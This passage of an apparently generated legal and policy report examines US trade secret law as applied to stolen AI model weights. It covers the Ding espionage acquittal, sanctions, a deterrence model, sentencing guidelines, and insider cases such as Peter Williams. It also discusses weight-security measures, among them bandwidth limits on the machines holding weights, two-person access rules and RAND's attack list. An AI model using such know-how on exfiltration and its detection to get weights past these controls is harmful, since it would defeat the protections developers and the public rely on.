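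The acquittal is easier to defend on the facts of Ding's case. He had no contract with a Chinese government body, and he could not easily have known that his crime would benefit a customer he hadn't found yet. His talent-plan application is the strongest evidence against him, because he was writing to a government programme about helping China. But people who apply for government money usually say that their project will help the country, and helping a country's industry is not quite the same as helping its government.

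Chhabria's remark that Ding did not intend to give the government any trade secrets is compatible with his 2025 ruling that disclosure is unnecessary. A defendant can be guilty without disclosing anything, but a plan to hand over secrets is the most obvious evidence that he meant a government to benefit, and without it prosecutors need other evidence.

Prosecutors had more evidence of Chinese government involvement in the case of Xiaoqing Zheng, a turbine engineer at General Electric. Zheng also had his own companies in China and presumably hoped to profit from them, but they had received support from Chinese officials and worked with state institutions, so the government's involvement went beyond a hope expressed in a business plan. In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

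In 2010 another California judge made much the same distinction as Chhabria in a case against two Silicon Valley engineers who had hoped to fund a chip company through a Chinese state research programme. The judge held that prosecutors had to show that the engineers meant to benefit the Chinese government, and that seeking a benefit from it was not enough.

Some such limit makes sense because local governments in China invest in many technology companies, and public universities are common customers. If hoping for a state customer were enough, almost any theft for a Chinese start-up would be espionage, and section 1832 would rarely be needed in those cases. Hickey and Hart (2020), in *Intellectual Property Violations and China*, note that American complaints about stolen secrets concern companies with no ties to the Chinese government as well as the government itself. Section 1831 applies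 only if the thief intends or knows that the government or a body tied to it will benefit.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the decision as awkward for the Justice Department, which has been presenting the theft of AI secrets as a matter of national security. The documents could have been just as useful to China's AI industry whichever offence Ding committed. A conviction under the economic espionage section depends on what the defendant intended or knew, not on how important the technology is or how much harm its loss could do.

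### The sentence and two appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding had faced up to 10 years on each theft count, and the short sentence makes the case a weaker warning to other engineers. Staying under a year may matter to Ding, a Chinese citizen, because American immigration law treats some thefts more severely if the sentence is a year or longer.

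Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the size of his fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000. Either fine is tiny compared with the cost of developing the technology.

MLex reports that Ding is appealing his theft convictions, and ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal. The Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offence, but it allows the government's appeal because the jury convicted Ding before Chhabria acquitted him. If the Ninth Circuit reverses the acquittal, it can restore the jury's verdict without another trial, and Ding would then face a new sentence.

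The standard for such an appeal, which The Next Web describes as demanding, is demanding mainly for the defendant. The appeals court will review the evidence afresh, in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and will uphold Ding's acquittal only if no rational jury could have convicted him. The government therefore has a better chance than Chhabria's blunt language suggests, though it still has to deal with how it presented the case to the jury.

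### Fujian Jinhua, where the state link was clear

The prosecution of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker, failed even though the company was state-owned and anything that benefited it would therefore almost certainly have benefited a foreign instrumentality. In 2018 a grand jury indicted it and United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese company, over memory-chip designs belonging to the American firm Micron. United Microelectronics pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine.

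Judge Maxine Chesney tried Fujian Jinhua without a jury and acquitted it of economic espionage and conspiracy in February 2024. She ruled orally, and the Daily Journal reports that her one-page order contained no substantive reasons, so the decision gives other courts little guidance on section 1831.

In Ding's case, prosecutors proved that he had stolen the secrets but not that he had done it for a foreign government. In the Fujian Jinhua case, the company's state ownership mostly established the link to a government, but prosecutors still had to prove that the company had knowingly taken part in a theft by other people. An AI developer could meet the same difficulty if its weights turned up at a foreign state laboratory, because the laboratory would say that it had received the file from a contractor and did not know its origin.

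The government can challenge only one of the two acquittals. Chesney's was final because no jury had convicted the company and an appeal could only have led to a second trial.

### Theft that crosses borders

Section 1837 of title 18 extends the EEA to conduct outside the United States if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if somebody committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. The act clearly covers an engineer who copies weights from a server in California and flies abroad with them, and an American who copies the same weights from a data centre in Norway. If a Norwegian employee copied them there for a Norwegian buyer, prosecutors would have to find some step that took place in the United States.

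Congress wrote section 1837 for criminal cases, but in 2016 it put the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) in the same chapter of the code. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit held that trade secret owners can therefore rely on section 1837 in civil suits too. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, had hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential documents and Motorola's source code with them. Hytera used these to build competing radios.

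Most of this happened in Asia, but Hytera had promoted the radios at trade shows in the United States. The court treated that promotion as use of the secrets and as an act that furthered the misappropriation, so Motorola could recover Hytera's profits from sales around the world. The court upheld an award of $135.8 million under the DTSA, plus twice that amount in extra damages, for a total of $407.4 million. It did not allow foreign damages for copyright infringement, which gives owners another reason to prefer trade secret claims.

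By this reasoning, a foreign company that stole weights and sold access to American customers would risk its worldwide profits from the model. The rule is less useful against a foreign government that runs the model in secret, because the government makes no sales and has no profits to recover. If a foreign company has no property in the United States, the owner of the weights has to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

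Criminal cases against foreign companies can also take many years and end without a conviction. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese steel group, after 15 years. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the department can't bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The case concerned DuPont's method for making a white pigment. Walter Liew, a California businessman who had sold the method to Pangang companies, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014.

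Part of the delay came from a dispute over whether Pangang was too close to the Chinese government to prosecute. Prosecutors called it a foreign instrumentality under section 1831, and Pangang claimed the immunity that another law gives to instrumentalities of foreign states. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim. A company can be an instrumentality under section 1831 without being one under the immunity law, which has a narrower definition that depends on a foreign state directly owning most of the company's shares.

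The government had more success with a simpler charge in November 2026, when a federal jury convicted Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, of conspiring to steal trade secrets and to evade American sanctions on Iran (Davis, 2026, *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*). To prove ordinary trade secret theft, prosecutors did not have to show that Huawei meant to benefit the Chinese government.

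### Sanctions without a trial

The government can also punish foreign companies without going to court. The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) became law on 5 January 2023. It provides for sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens the country's security or economy. It also covers those who significantly support such a theft, and companies that the offenders own or control. The government can impose these sanctions without a conviction or any link to a foreign state.

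The State Department first used the Act on 24 February 2026, three years after it became law. It sanctioned the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company, which trades as Operation Zero, and a related firm in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). They had dealt in secrets that Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor, stole from his employer.

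On 19 October, two months after Ding's espionage acquittal, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him:

- Zhisuan, for knowingly engaging in or benefiting from the theft;
- MiraclePlus, for supporting it with seed money; and
- two MiraclePlus investment funds and a company that one of them owns, because of their ties to MiraclePlus.

The Act applies only to thefts on or after January 5, 2023, the day it became law, so the State Department said that the theft had occurred "on or after" that date. Ding started uploading in May 2022, but his last few months of uploads meet that condition.

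Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury put the entities on its menu-based sanctions list, which it normally uses for measures short of an asset freeze. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the government also froze their American assets. Investors have until 19 January 2027 to end their dealings with MiraclePlus and its related entities, but this grace period does not cover Zhisuan.

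The sanctions may hurt MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan. A young company in Shanghai that sells to Chinese customers can manage without American investors, but a venture capital firm may have foreign money in its funds and back start-ups that want more. MiraclePlus was sanctioned for investing in a company whose founder had taken Google's documents. The finding does not establish that MiraclePlus took any itself, as EconoTimes notes, and no court tested the evidence before the sanctions took effect. Other investors therefore have a strong reason to ask where a founder who has just left an American AI company got the technology.

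China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition," promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response, and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions cannot recover the documents or show who else has copies. Because the Act covers only foreign persons, the State Department could not use it against an American company that hired an engineer for the same purpose.

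## How far these laws deter

Sanctions cannot bring back a copied model, so much of the value of these laws lies in discouraging employees from taking one. Whether they do depends on how likely employees are to be caught, how severe and how swift the punishment is, and how much they stand to gain.

### A simple model of the decision

Economists usually analyse the decision to steal as a gamble, following Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose an engineer would gain G by taking a model but, if caught, would lose that gain and suffer a penalty worth S. If the chance of being caught is p, the engineer's expected gain is (1 − p)G − pS. Theft is therefore worthwhile on average only if p is less than G/(G + S).

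Suppose, for illustration, that G is $10 million. If the penalty is equivalent to a $2 million loss, theft pays unless the chance of being caught exceeds 83% (10/12). If the penalty is equivalent to a $20 million loss, that threshold falls to 33% (10/30).

If the engineer keeps the gain even when caught, for example because a buyer has already paid into a foreign account, theft pays unless the chance of being caught (p) exceeds the gain divided by the penalty (G/S). That threshold is 50% with the $20 million penalty. With the $2 million penalty, theft pays even if the engineer is certain to be caught.

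Delay weakens deterrence further. Suppose the engineer discounts a penalty by 20% for each year before it arrives. A $20 million penalty four years away then feels like about $8.2 million, which is less than the gain, so it no longer deters someone who expects to keep the money.

For most AI engineers, the largest penalty is probably damage to their career, rather than prison or a fine. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, within weeks of the alleged copying, long before any court could decide whether he was liable. Someone who earns millions of dollars a year would lose far more from two years out of the field than from the fines in recent cases, which have been around $100,000 or less.

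Engineers also often gain little by taking files to a rival. The rival will pay a good engineer well for skill alone, so the files add little to the offer and could ruin it. This suggests that most engineers who are only changing jobs should be easy to deter. The law has much less effect on someone who plans to sell the weights abroad, use them to start a company or use the model to gain power.

### Certainty, severity and speed

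Criminologists have mostly studied ordinary crime. Daniel Nagin reviewed that research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much better evidence that raising the chance of being caught deters crime than that lengthening already long sentences does. Deterrence also depends on how likely offenders think they are to be caught, which may be far from the real chance.

Longer sentences do deter some crime. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) studied California's three-strikes law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third felony. They compared these people with others who had also been tried for two serious offences but were convicted of a lesser offence for one of them. The threat of the longer sentence reduced felony arrests by 17% to 20%, a modest effect for such a large increase in punishment.

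The evidence on whether swift punishment deters crime is mixed. In a Hawaiian programme called HOPE, judges immediately sent probationers who failed a drug test to jail for a few days. A 2009 randomised evaluation found that participants were 55% less likely than the control group to be arrested for a new crime. A later trial with about 1,500 people in four other places found no clear reduction in arrests.

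Office workers may respond differently. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) asked 269 computer users at eight companies how they would act in imagined cases of computer misuse. The severity of the expected punishment influenced their answers more than its certainty did. A survey of intentions is weaker evidence than arrest records, but these computer users resemble AI engineers much more than Hawaiian probationers do. Highly paid people with time to plan may well take a long prison sentence seriously if they think there is a real chance of getting one.

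### How insiders get caught

Most of the known cases began with a log, a careless remark or a tip. Departing employees rightly get the most attention. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme found that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. xAI found Li's alleged copying when it reviewed logs after he resigned.

Logs help only if somebody reads them. Google had Anthony Levandowski's downloads on record for a year before a misdirected email led it to think they might be important. Linwei Ding's uploads escaped notice even longer. According to his 2024 indictment, Google noticed other uploads he made from China in December 2023. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Google searched his older records only after it learned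 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. By then, 19 months had passed since his first upload.

Part of the reason is that Ding's copying and pasting removed the information that identified Google as the author, according to a Google security manager's testimony reported by Law360. AI tools could make such disguise easier. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, a law firm alert, warns that material an employee has run through AI may bear little resemblance to its source. This helps someone who takes documents or code more than someone who takes weights, because a weights file must keep nearly all of its numbers to remain useful.

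Employees who take code sometimes reveal it by talking, but a lawsuit can still take years to follow. In December 2025 X, the social media company, sued its former engineer Yao Yue over source code. According to Heather Meeker's *X Sues Over Open Source "Exfiltration"* (2025), the complaint relies on comments Yue allegedly made about taking code to benefit her new company, and on messages asking a former colleague to push a project through. The dispute dates back to Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022, about three years before the lawsuit.

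Buyers can also turn out to be undercover agents. In a case over battery-making technology, according to the Department of Justice, undercover agents met one of two sellers at a trade show, and the other seller later emailed an agent a 66-page proposal containing at least half a dozen of the victim's drawings. An engineer who tries to sell model weights to a stranger takes the same risk and has no safe way to check the buyer's identity.

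Chats with AI assistants are a newer source of evidence. On 10 November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer in a New York state court. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports Dorsia's allegation that he used a Claude account the company paid for to plan his move to Rumor, a rival start-up. According to the complaint, he ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information.

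If the chats are genuine, they could be valuable evidence of intent. Unlike a log that records the copying of a file, they may show why someone copied it and that they knew it was wrong. But such evidence is available only against people who plan a theft on an account their employer can read, and fewer will do that once the case is well known.

### How often prosecutors bring charges

Criminal cases are rare. *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* (2020), a chapter of a legal treatise, counts about 206 prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) from 1996 to 2019, or eight to nine a year. The yearly total peaked at 16 in 2002 and fell to 3 in 2016. Only 18 involved economic espionage. Most of the people charged were current or former employees of the victim, and prosecutors charged companies in fewer than ten cases.

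The number has not grown much since. In fiscal 2023, prosecutors charged five cases of trade secret theft and none of economic espionage, compared with 21 cases of trafficking in counterfeit goods, according to the Department of Justice's *PRO IP Act Annual Report FY 2023*. TRAC, a data project at Syracuse University, lists six prosecutions and three convictions for trade secret theft in part of fiscal 2026. These two numbers do not give a conviction rate, because convictions often come from charges filed in an earlier year.

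Civil suits are far more common than criminal prosecutions. Companies filed a record 1,500 federal trade secret cases in 2025, according to the ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says*. The article also reports that fewer cases now settle and that cases take longer to finish. Charles River Associates' *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2025) found 36 new cases mentioning artificial intelligence in the first half of 2025, up from 20 a year earlier.

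Many civil suits are weak or concern a dispute between two businesses. If one in ten of the 1,500 suits involves a real theft by an employee, there are 150 such thefts a year, compared with five to ten prosecutions. A thief whose employer had already found enough evidence to sue would then face roughly a 3% to 7% chance of criminal charges. Counting thefts that nobody discovers would lower the figure further.

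An engineer who took an advanced model would face a much higher chance than that, because prosecutors choose their cases. Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025) says that foreign involvement is the factor most likely to turn a civil dispute into a criminal case, and that minor thefts between American companies rarely interest prosecutors. Taking weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars would not be a minor theft, and the FBI searched Li's home within about a month of the alleged copying even though the rival was American.

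Nobody knows how many thefts go undiscovered. Accusations between AI companies suggest that employees still take files despite the publicity around earlier cases. Apple told a court that it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI then alleged that one of its own former employees had given Apple files about an unreleased product (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Both claims come from companies suing each other, so they are poor evidence of how common theft is.

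### How judges measure the loss

Federal sentencing guidelines, which advise judges but don't bind them, convert an offence level into a range of months in prison. Theft of a trade secret starts at level 6. The level then rises with the loss the thief caused or intended to cause the owner, whichever is greater.

Levandowski's plea agreement put the loss at up to $1.5 million, which added 14 offense levels under the loss table then in force. A guilty plea usually subtracts three, which brings the total to level 17, or 24 to 30 months for a first offender. His 18-month sentence was below that range.

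Under the same table, the sentencing range for stealing a model depends heavily on how the judge measures the loss. If the model cost $300 million to develop and the judge counts all of it, the offense level rises by 28, to 34. The range for a first offender convicted at trial is then 151 to 188 months, which is more than the 10-year maximum for a single count. If the judge finds that the owner lost nothing because it still has the model and the thief never used the copy, the level stays at 6 and the range is zero to six months.

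The sentencing guidelines allow judges to use a trade secret's development cost to estimate the loss, but an appeals court has limited this. In *United States v. Pu* (2016), a financial analyst copied trading software from two employers, used some of it to trade on his own account and lost about $40,000. The trial judge put the intended loss at roughly $12 million, based on the software's development cost, and sentenced him to 36 months in prison. The Seventh Circuit threw out the sentence because the evidence did not show that Pu intended to cause the owners a loss of that size.

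The court's reasoning in *Pu* is sound for an analyst who trades alone at home. It fits less well when a rival gets a model's weights, because the rival avoids the cost of developing the model and the owner loses much of its lead. But an AI engineer caught before using or selling a copy will cite the case.

A foreign connection also raises the sentence. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress told the Sentencing Commission to examine whether its sentencing guidelines were tough enough on trade secret theft and economic espionage. In 2013 the Commission raised the offense level by two if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States, and by four if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government.

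### Three sentences

The sentences in three recent cases don't closely follow the commercial value of what the employees took.

| Defendant | What he took | Prison sentence | Time from last known copying to sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | Self-driving car files | 18 months, never served | More than 4½ years |
| Chenguang Gong | Designs for missile-detecting sensors | 46 months | About 2½ years |
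| Linwei Ding | Documents on AI supercomputers | One day less than a year | About 3 years and 4 months |

Gong worked for a research company near Los Angeles for about three months in 2023. According to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, he moved more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices in under a month, over 1,800 of them after he had accepted a job with one of the company's main competitors. The files included designs for sensors that detect missile launches from space. The department said the secrets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of ordinary trade secret theft. He was sentenced to nearly four years in prison, a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution.

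Gong's sentence was nearly four times as long as Ding's, although Gong admitted guilt and Ding went to trial. The military use of the sensors in Gong's case probably explains much of the difference, as does Ding's judge, Vince Chhabria, who had called Ding's theft feeble. The Washington Times (2026) reported after the verdict that Ding faced up to 70 years for theft and 105 for espionage. Such totals assume the maximum sentence for every count, served consecutively, which almost never happens. An engineer who reads only the headlines will overestimate the risk, which strengthens deterrence until the actual sentence is announced.

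Some defendants serve even less time. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a man in Arizona who admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor design data was sentenced to time served.

### What stronger trade secret law has done

It's very hard to measure whether stronger laws reduce theft, because a fall in known thefts could mean that employees steal less or that they hide it better. Economists have instead studied effects they can see, such as research spending, patents and job changes. American states strengthened their laws in different years, so economists compare companies or inventors in states that had done so with similar ones elsewhere.

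Ivan Png used this method in *Law and Innovation* (2017) to study the spread of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most states adopted from the 1980s onwards. He linked stronger protection to more research spending by large companies and by high-technology companies. Supporters of these laws would hope for this effect, since a company has more reason to pay for research if its employees cannot easily take the results.

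Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) found that inventors became less innovative, judging by their patents, in states whose courts had accepted "inevitable disclosure" than in other states. This doctrine lets an employer block a job move without proof of misuse. They thought the most likely reason was that people who can't easily change jobs have less to gain from impressing other employers. Companies may also have kept some inventions secret instead of patenting them, in which case the true decline would be smaller than the one measured from patents.

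The best-known evidence on mobility comes from Michigan, which began enforcing non-compete agreements in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in states that did not enforce them. The drop was larger among inventors with narrow technical specialties, as many AI researchers have.

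None of these studies covers a field that changes as fast as AI, and none measures theft. Together, they support laws against taking files more than laws that restrict where people work. Honest engineers lose nothing under a ban on copying weights, but a rule that makes researchers afraid to describe past work in interviews also discourages a lot of lawful and useful conversation.

### Why stolen weights are different

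Police who find a stolen weights file can delete that copy but cannot show that it was the only one. Even an engineer who cooperates fully may not know what a buyer did with the file. Courts can therefore recover money more easily than the model, so a thief who is caught is more likely to keep some of the gain than someone who stole a car, which police can return to its owner.

The owner may also not notice the theft, because its own copy still works. In the 39 days between Li's alleged copying and the court's order, someone with stolen weights and enough processors could have used them to search for software flaws or produce training data for another model.

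A single theft can also undo the benefit of deterring many others, because once one engineer posts a model's weights online, everyone who wants the model can have it. By contrast, deterring nine car thieves out of ten still lets nine owners keep their cars. The level of deterrence that society accepts for ordinary theft is therefore too low for a model that could do great harm.

### Suspicion of scientists of Chinese origin

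Strict enforcement has also harmed people who did nothing wrong. *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* describes two cases in which prosecutors charged other offences instead of trade secret theft. In 2015 they accused Xiaoxing Xi, a professor at Temple University, of sending China the design of a device called a pocket heater. They dropped the case after learning that the blueprints showed a different device. They also accused Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, of passing on information about American dams, then dropped all charges a week before trial without explanation.

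*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), by law professor Andrew Kim, examines a sample of 136 EEA cases with 187 defendants from 1997 to 2015. Kim estimated defendants' ethnicity from their names. Those with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants before 2009 and 52% from 2009 on. About 21% of defendants with Chinese names were never found guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names. Convicted defendants with Chinese names also received sentences about twice as long as those with Western names.

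If prosecutors had demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, the two groups should have had similar conviction rates. This makes the gap in convictions better evidence of bias than the rising share of Chinese defendants, which could reflect more theft connected with China. But the gap could also arise because espionage charges are harder to prove, as Ding's acquittal showed, and defendants with ties to China face more of them. The sentencing guidelines recommend harsher sentences for theft for use abroad, which may explain some of the difference in prison terms. The sample is also small enough that a few cases could noticeably change the percentages.

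Defenders of these prosecutions can point to people like Gong. He had applied repeatedly to Chinese government talent programmes since about 2014, proposed to develop components that he said had military uses, and wrote in 2019 that he "took a risk" by travelling to China because he worked for an American military company. Investigators would have been negligent to ignore this record. But many innocent scientists have also applied to such programmes or worked with Chinese universities.

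The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to focus on such threats. Its first case was the one against Fujian Jinhua and United Microelectronics, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *3 Trends in Criminal Trade Secret Prosecution*. *MIT Technology Review* later examined 77 cases connected with the programme and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Many of the other cases concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had not found that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

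The fear was widespread. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The fear is still a serious problem for AI. The research group MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who had earned it in the United States. If enough of them leave, they will lawfully take far more know-how with them than Ding took in documents.

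### Stiffer penalties or better locks

The first argument for stiffer penalties is that recent ones have been light. Longer prison sentences also need no new technology and don't slow down honest researchers. Someone buying a stolen model can promise to pay the employee's fines and damages, but can't serve the employee's prison sentence.

The weakness of this argument is that thieves are unlikely to be caught. If the chance of being caught is 10%, a thief who expects to keep a $10 million gain is deterred only by a penalty as bad as losing more than $100 million. Few engineers have that much money. Some people might consider a long prison term that bad, but judges have so far been unwilling to impose one. Raising the maximum sentences would change little while judges sentence so far below the existing ones.

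Technical security can stop people whom no penalty would deter. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 20 employees can copy the weights and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If stiffer penalties halve each person's chance, that chance falls to about 10%. If the company instead limits access to five of them, each still with a 1% chance, it falls to about 5%.

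RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's systems. It advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored machines and to set up programmes against insider threats. It also warns that protection against the most capable governments would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies.

The large size of model weights also helps protect them, because a company can limit how much data may leave the machines that hold them. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day, copying it through that channel would take 100 days, which gives a security team time to notice. Answers to customers are mostly text, which takes up little space, so the limit need not disrupt the service much. Anthropic announced early controls of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that a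 second person must approve access to the weights. However, it did not promise that its security standard at the time would protect against sophisticated insiders, who are the main threat here.

Security measures such as requiring a colleague's approval to debug a model slow engineers down. Bandwidth limits don't stop an employee from taking a training method that fits in a short message or in the employee's memory. Companies therefore have to rely more on the law to protect methods, even though their misuse is the hardest to prove.

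Security measures and legal penalties also reinforce each other. Better logs make existing penalties more effective by raising the chance of being caught, and a rule that requires two people to open the weights forces a thief to find an accomplice, who might report the plan. Since there is stronger evidence that likely punishment deters than that severe punishment does, and stolen weights can't be recovered, spending on access controls and monitoring looks like a better first step than longer sentences.

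Developers may still spend too little on security. A company bears the full burden when security slows its research, but if someone uses its stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital bears much of the harm. A legal duty to protect the weights could correct that imbalance, but longer sentences for thieves do not. California's SB 53 partly addresses it by requiring large developers of advanced models to publish how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by people inside or outside the company, but the law does not set a minimum level of security.

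## When the person misusing the model runs the company

Access limits, logs and the threat of a lawsuit help a company control its employees, but they are much less useful against the person who decides who gets access, who reads the logs and whether the company sues.

### The owner's consent

Trade secret law protects the owner of a secret, so the owner's consent ends most liability. A use or disclosure that the owner agrees to is neither misappropriation under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) nor a crime under the Economic Espionage Act, even if it harms other people. Under the DTSA, consent can be express or implied.

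The United States Code defines a trade secret's owner as the person or entity that holds rightful title to the secret or a licence in it. At an AI developer, the owner is normally the company, not its chief executive or a founder who holds most of the shares. A leader who uses the model for private ends is therefore using the company's property without permission, unless somebody with authority has consented on the company's behalf.

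### Who can consent for a company

A senior officer's permission is usually enough for everyday decisions. xAI's employment agreement lets an officer authorise a disclosure. The contract quoted in the U.S. District Court's *Nucor Steel v. Mauer* (2010) let the steelmaker's president or any vice president authorise one in writing.

A company can also require its board's consent before confidential information is disclosed. The Fourth Circuit's *Tobacco Technology, Inc v. Taiga International N.V* (2010) concerned Ronald Whitehead, the president of a Maryland company that made tobacco flavourings. The bylaws put him in charge of all its affairs, and he signed contracts without asking the board. But he had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that required the board's written consent before he disclosed confidential information. In 2000 he agreed to let one of the company's chemists develop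 flavours for Taiga, a Belgian distributor where he was also a director, and the chemist created 69. The company later sued, claiming Whitehead had given away its trade secrets without authority.

Judge Duncan accepted that the nondisclosure agreement limited Whitehead's authority. The company still lost because the flavours did not exist when he made the deal, so he had given away no secrets. The decision is unpublished and applies Maryland law, so other courts needn't follow it, but it suggests that an AI developer could limit its chief executive with a similar clause. It also suggests that an executive could get around the clause by assigning the company's researchers to build a new model for a private venture, since that may not disclose any existing secret.

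Whitehead's conflict of interest did not undo the deal either. Maryland law upholds such a deal if the board knew of the conflict and approved, or if the terms were fair and reasonable to the company. Duncan found them fair because the company was close to bankruptcy and Taiga took over the cost of the chemist's laboratory. The test is fairness to the company, so harm to the public would not count.

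The company had also waited too long to bring its other claims. It said it had not known of the final agreement, but the law presumes that a company knows what its president knows, unless the president has completely abandoned its interests. A chief executive who misuses a model while otherwise running the company well probably hasn't done that. If courts applied the same reasoning to the DTSA, its three-year limit could run out before the other directors learned of the misuse.

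A controlling shareholder cannot consent for the company just by owning shares, because the company is a separate legal person. But a shareholder with enough votes can replace the directors with people who will consent.

### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Peter Williams was a senior executive at Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, but he acted without anyone's permission. He is an Australian who worked for his country's electronic spy agency before joining Trenchant. The company writes exploits, which are tools for breaking into devices through flaws in their software, and sells them only to the American government and select allies.

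Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer Even After Learning* (2025) reports that Williams's job gave him access to the offline network where Trenchant kept its code. He copied code to a portable hard drive, moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that identified him or the company. In April 2022, under the name John Taylor, he signed a contract worth about $240,000 with a Russian broker. Over the next three years he sold the broker eight components. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* values the contracts at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million.

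Trenchant made Williams general manager in October 2024. That month it learned that a foreign broker had part of one of its products, and it had Williams oversee the internal investigation. The investigation found that a former employee had improperly gone online from an isolated device, but found no other breach of the secure network. According to Zero Day, the company then fired one of Williams's subordinates, and prosecutors say Williams stood by while the worker took the blame. In June 2025 Williams sold another tool for $500,000, delivering it days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. In August the agents confronted him with their evidence and he confessed.

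Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft under section 1832. The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), says he intended the secrets to go to a buyer in Russia but does not charge him with economic espionage. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the broker would resell the tools to the Russian government. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* quotes the lawyer telling the court that if prosecutors had believed he knew, "this case would involve different, more serious, charges". The argument is not entirely convincing, because the broker openly advertised that it supplied that government.

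The ordinary theft charge was enough for a long sentence. On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan gave Williams 87 months in prison, more than seven times Linwei Ding's term. She found that the theft "necessarily implicates national security", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The United States sanctioned the broker the same day. Williams eventually owed $11.3 million in restitution, although prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

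An AI executive who secretly sold model weights would face the same charge, because a senior position does not give someone the authority to sell the company's secrets for private profit. The sale would also breach the confidentiality agreement that executives usually sign. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would add little to the case, because after *Van Buren* a bad motive does not make permitted access a violation of the Act.

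Williams's case is less reassuring about detection, because the company's investigation failed while he was overseeing it and the FBI had to find him. An AI developer could reduce this risk by having investigators report to independent directors when a suspect might be a senior manager.

### A chief executive with the board's approval

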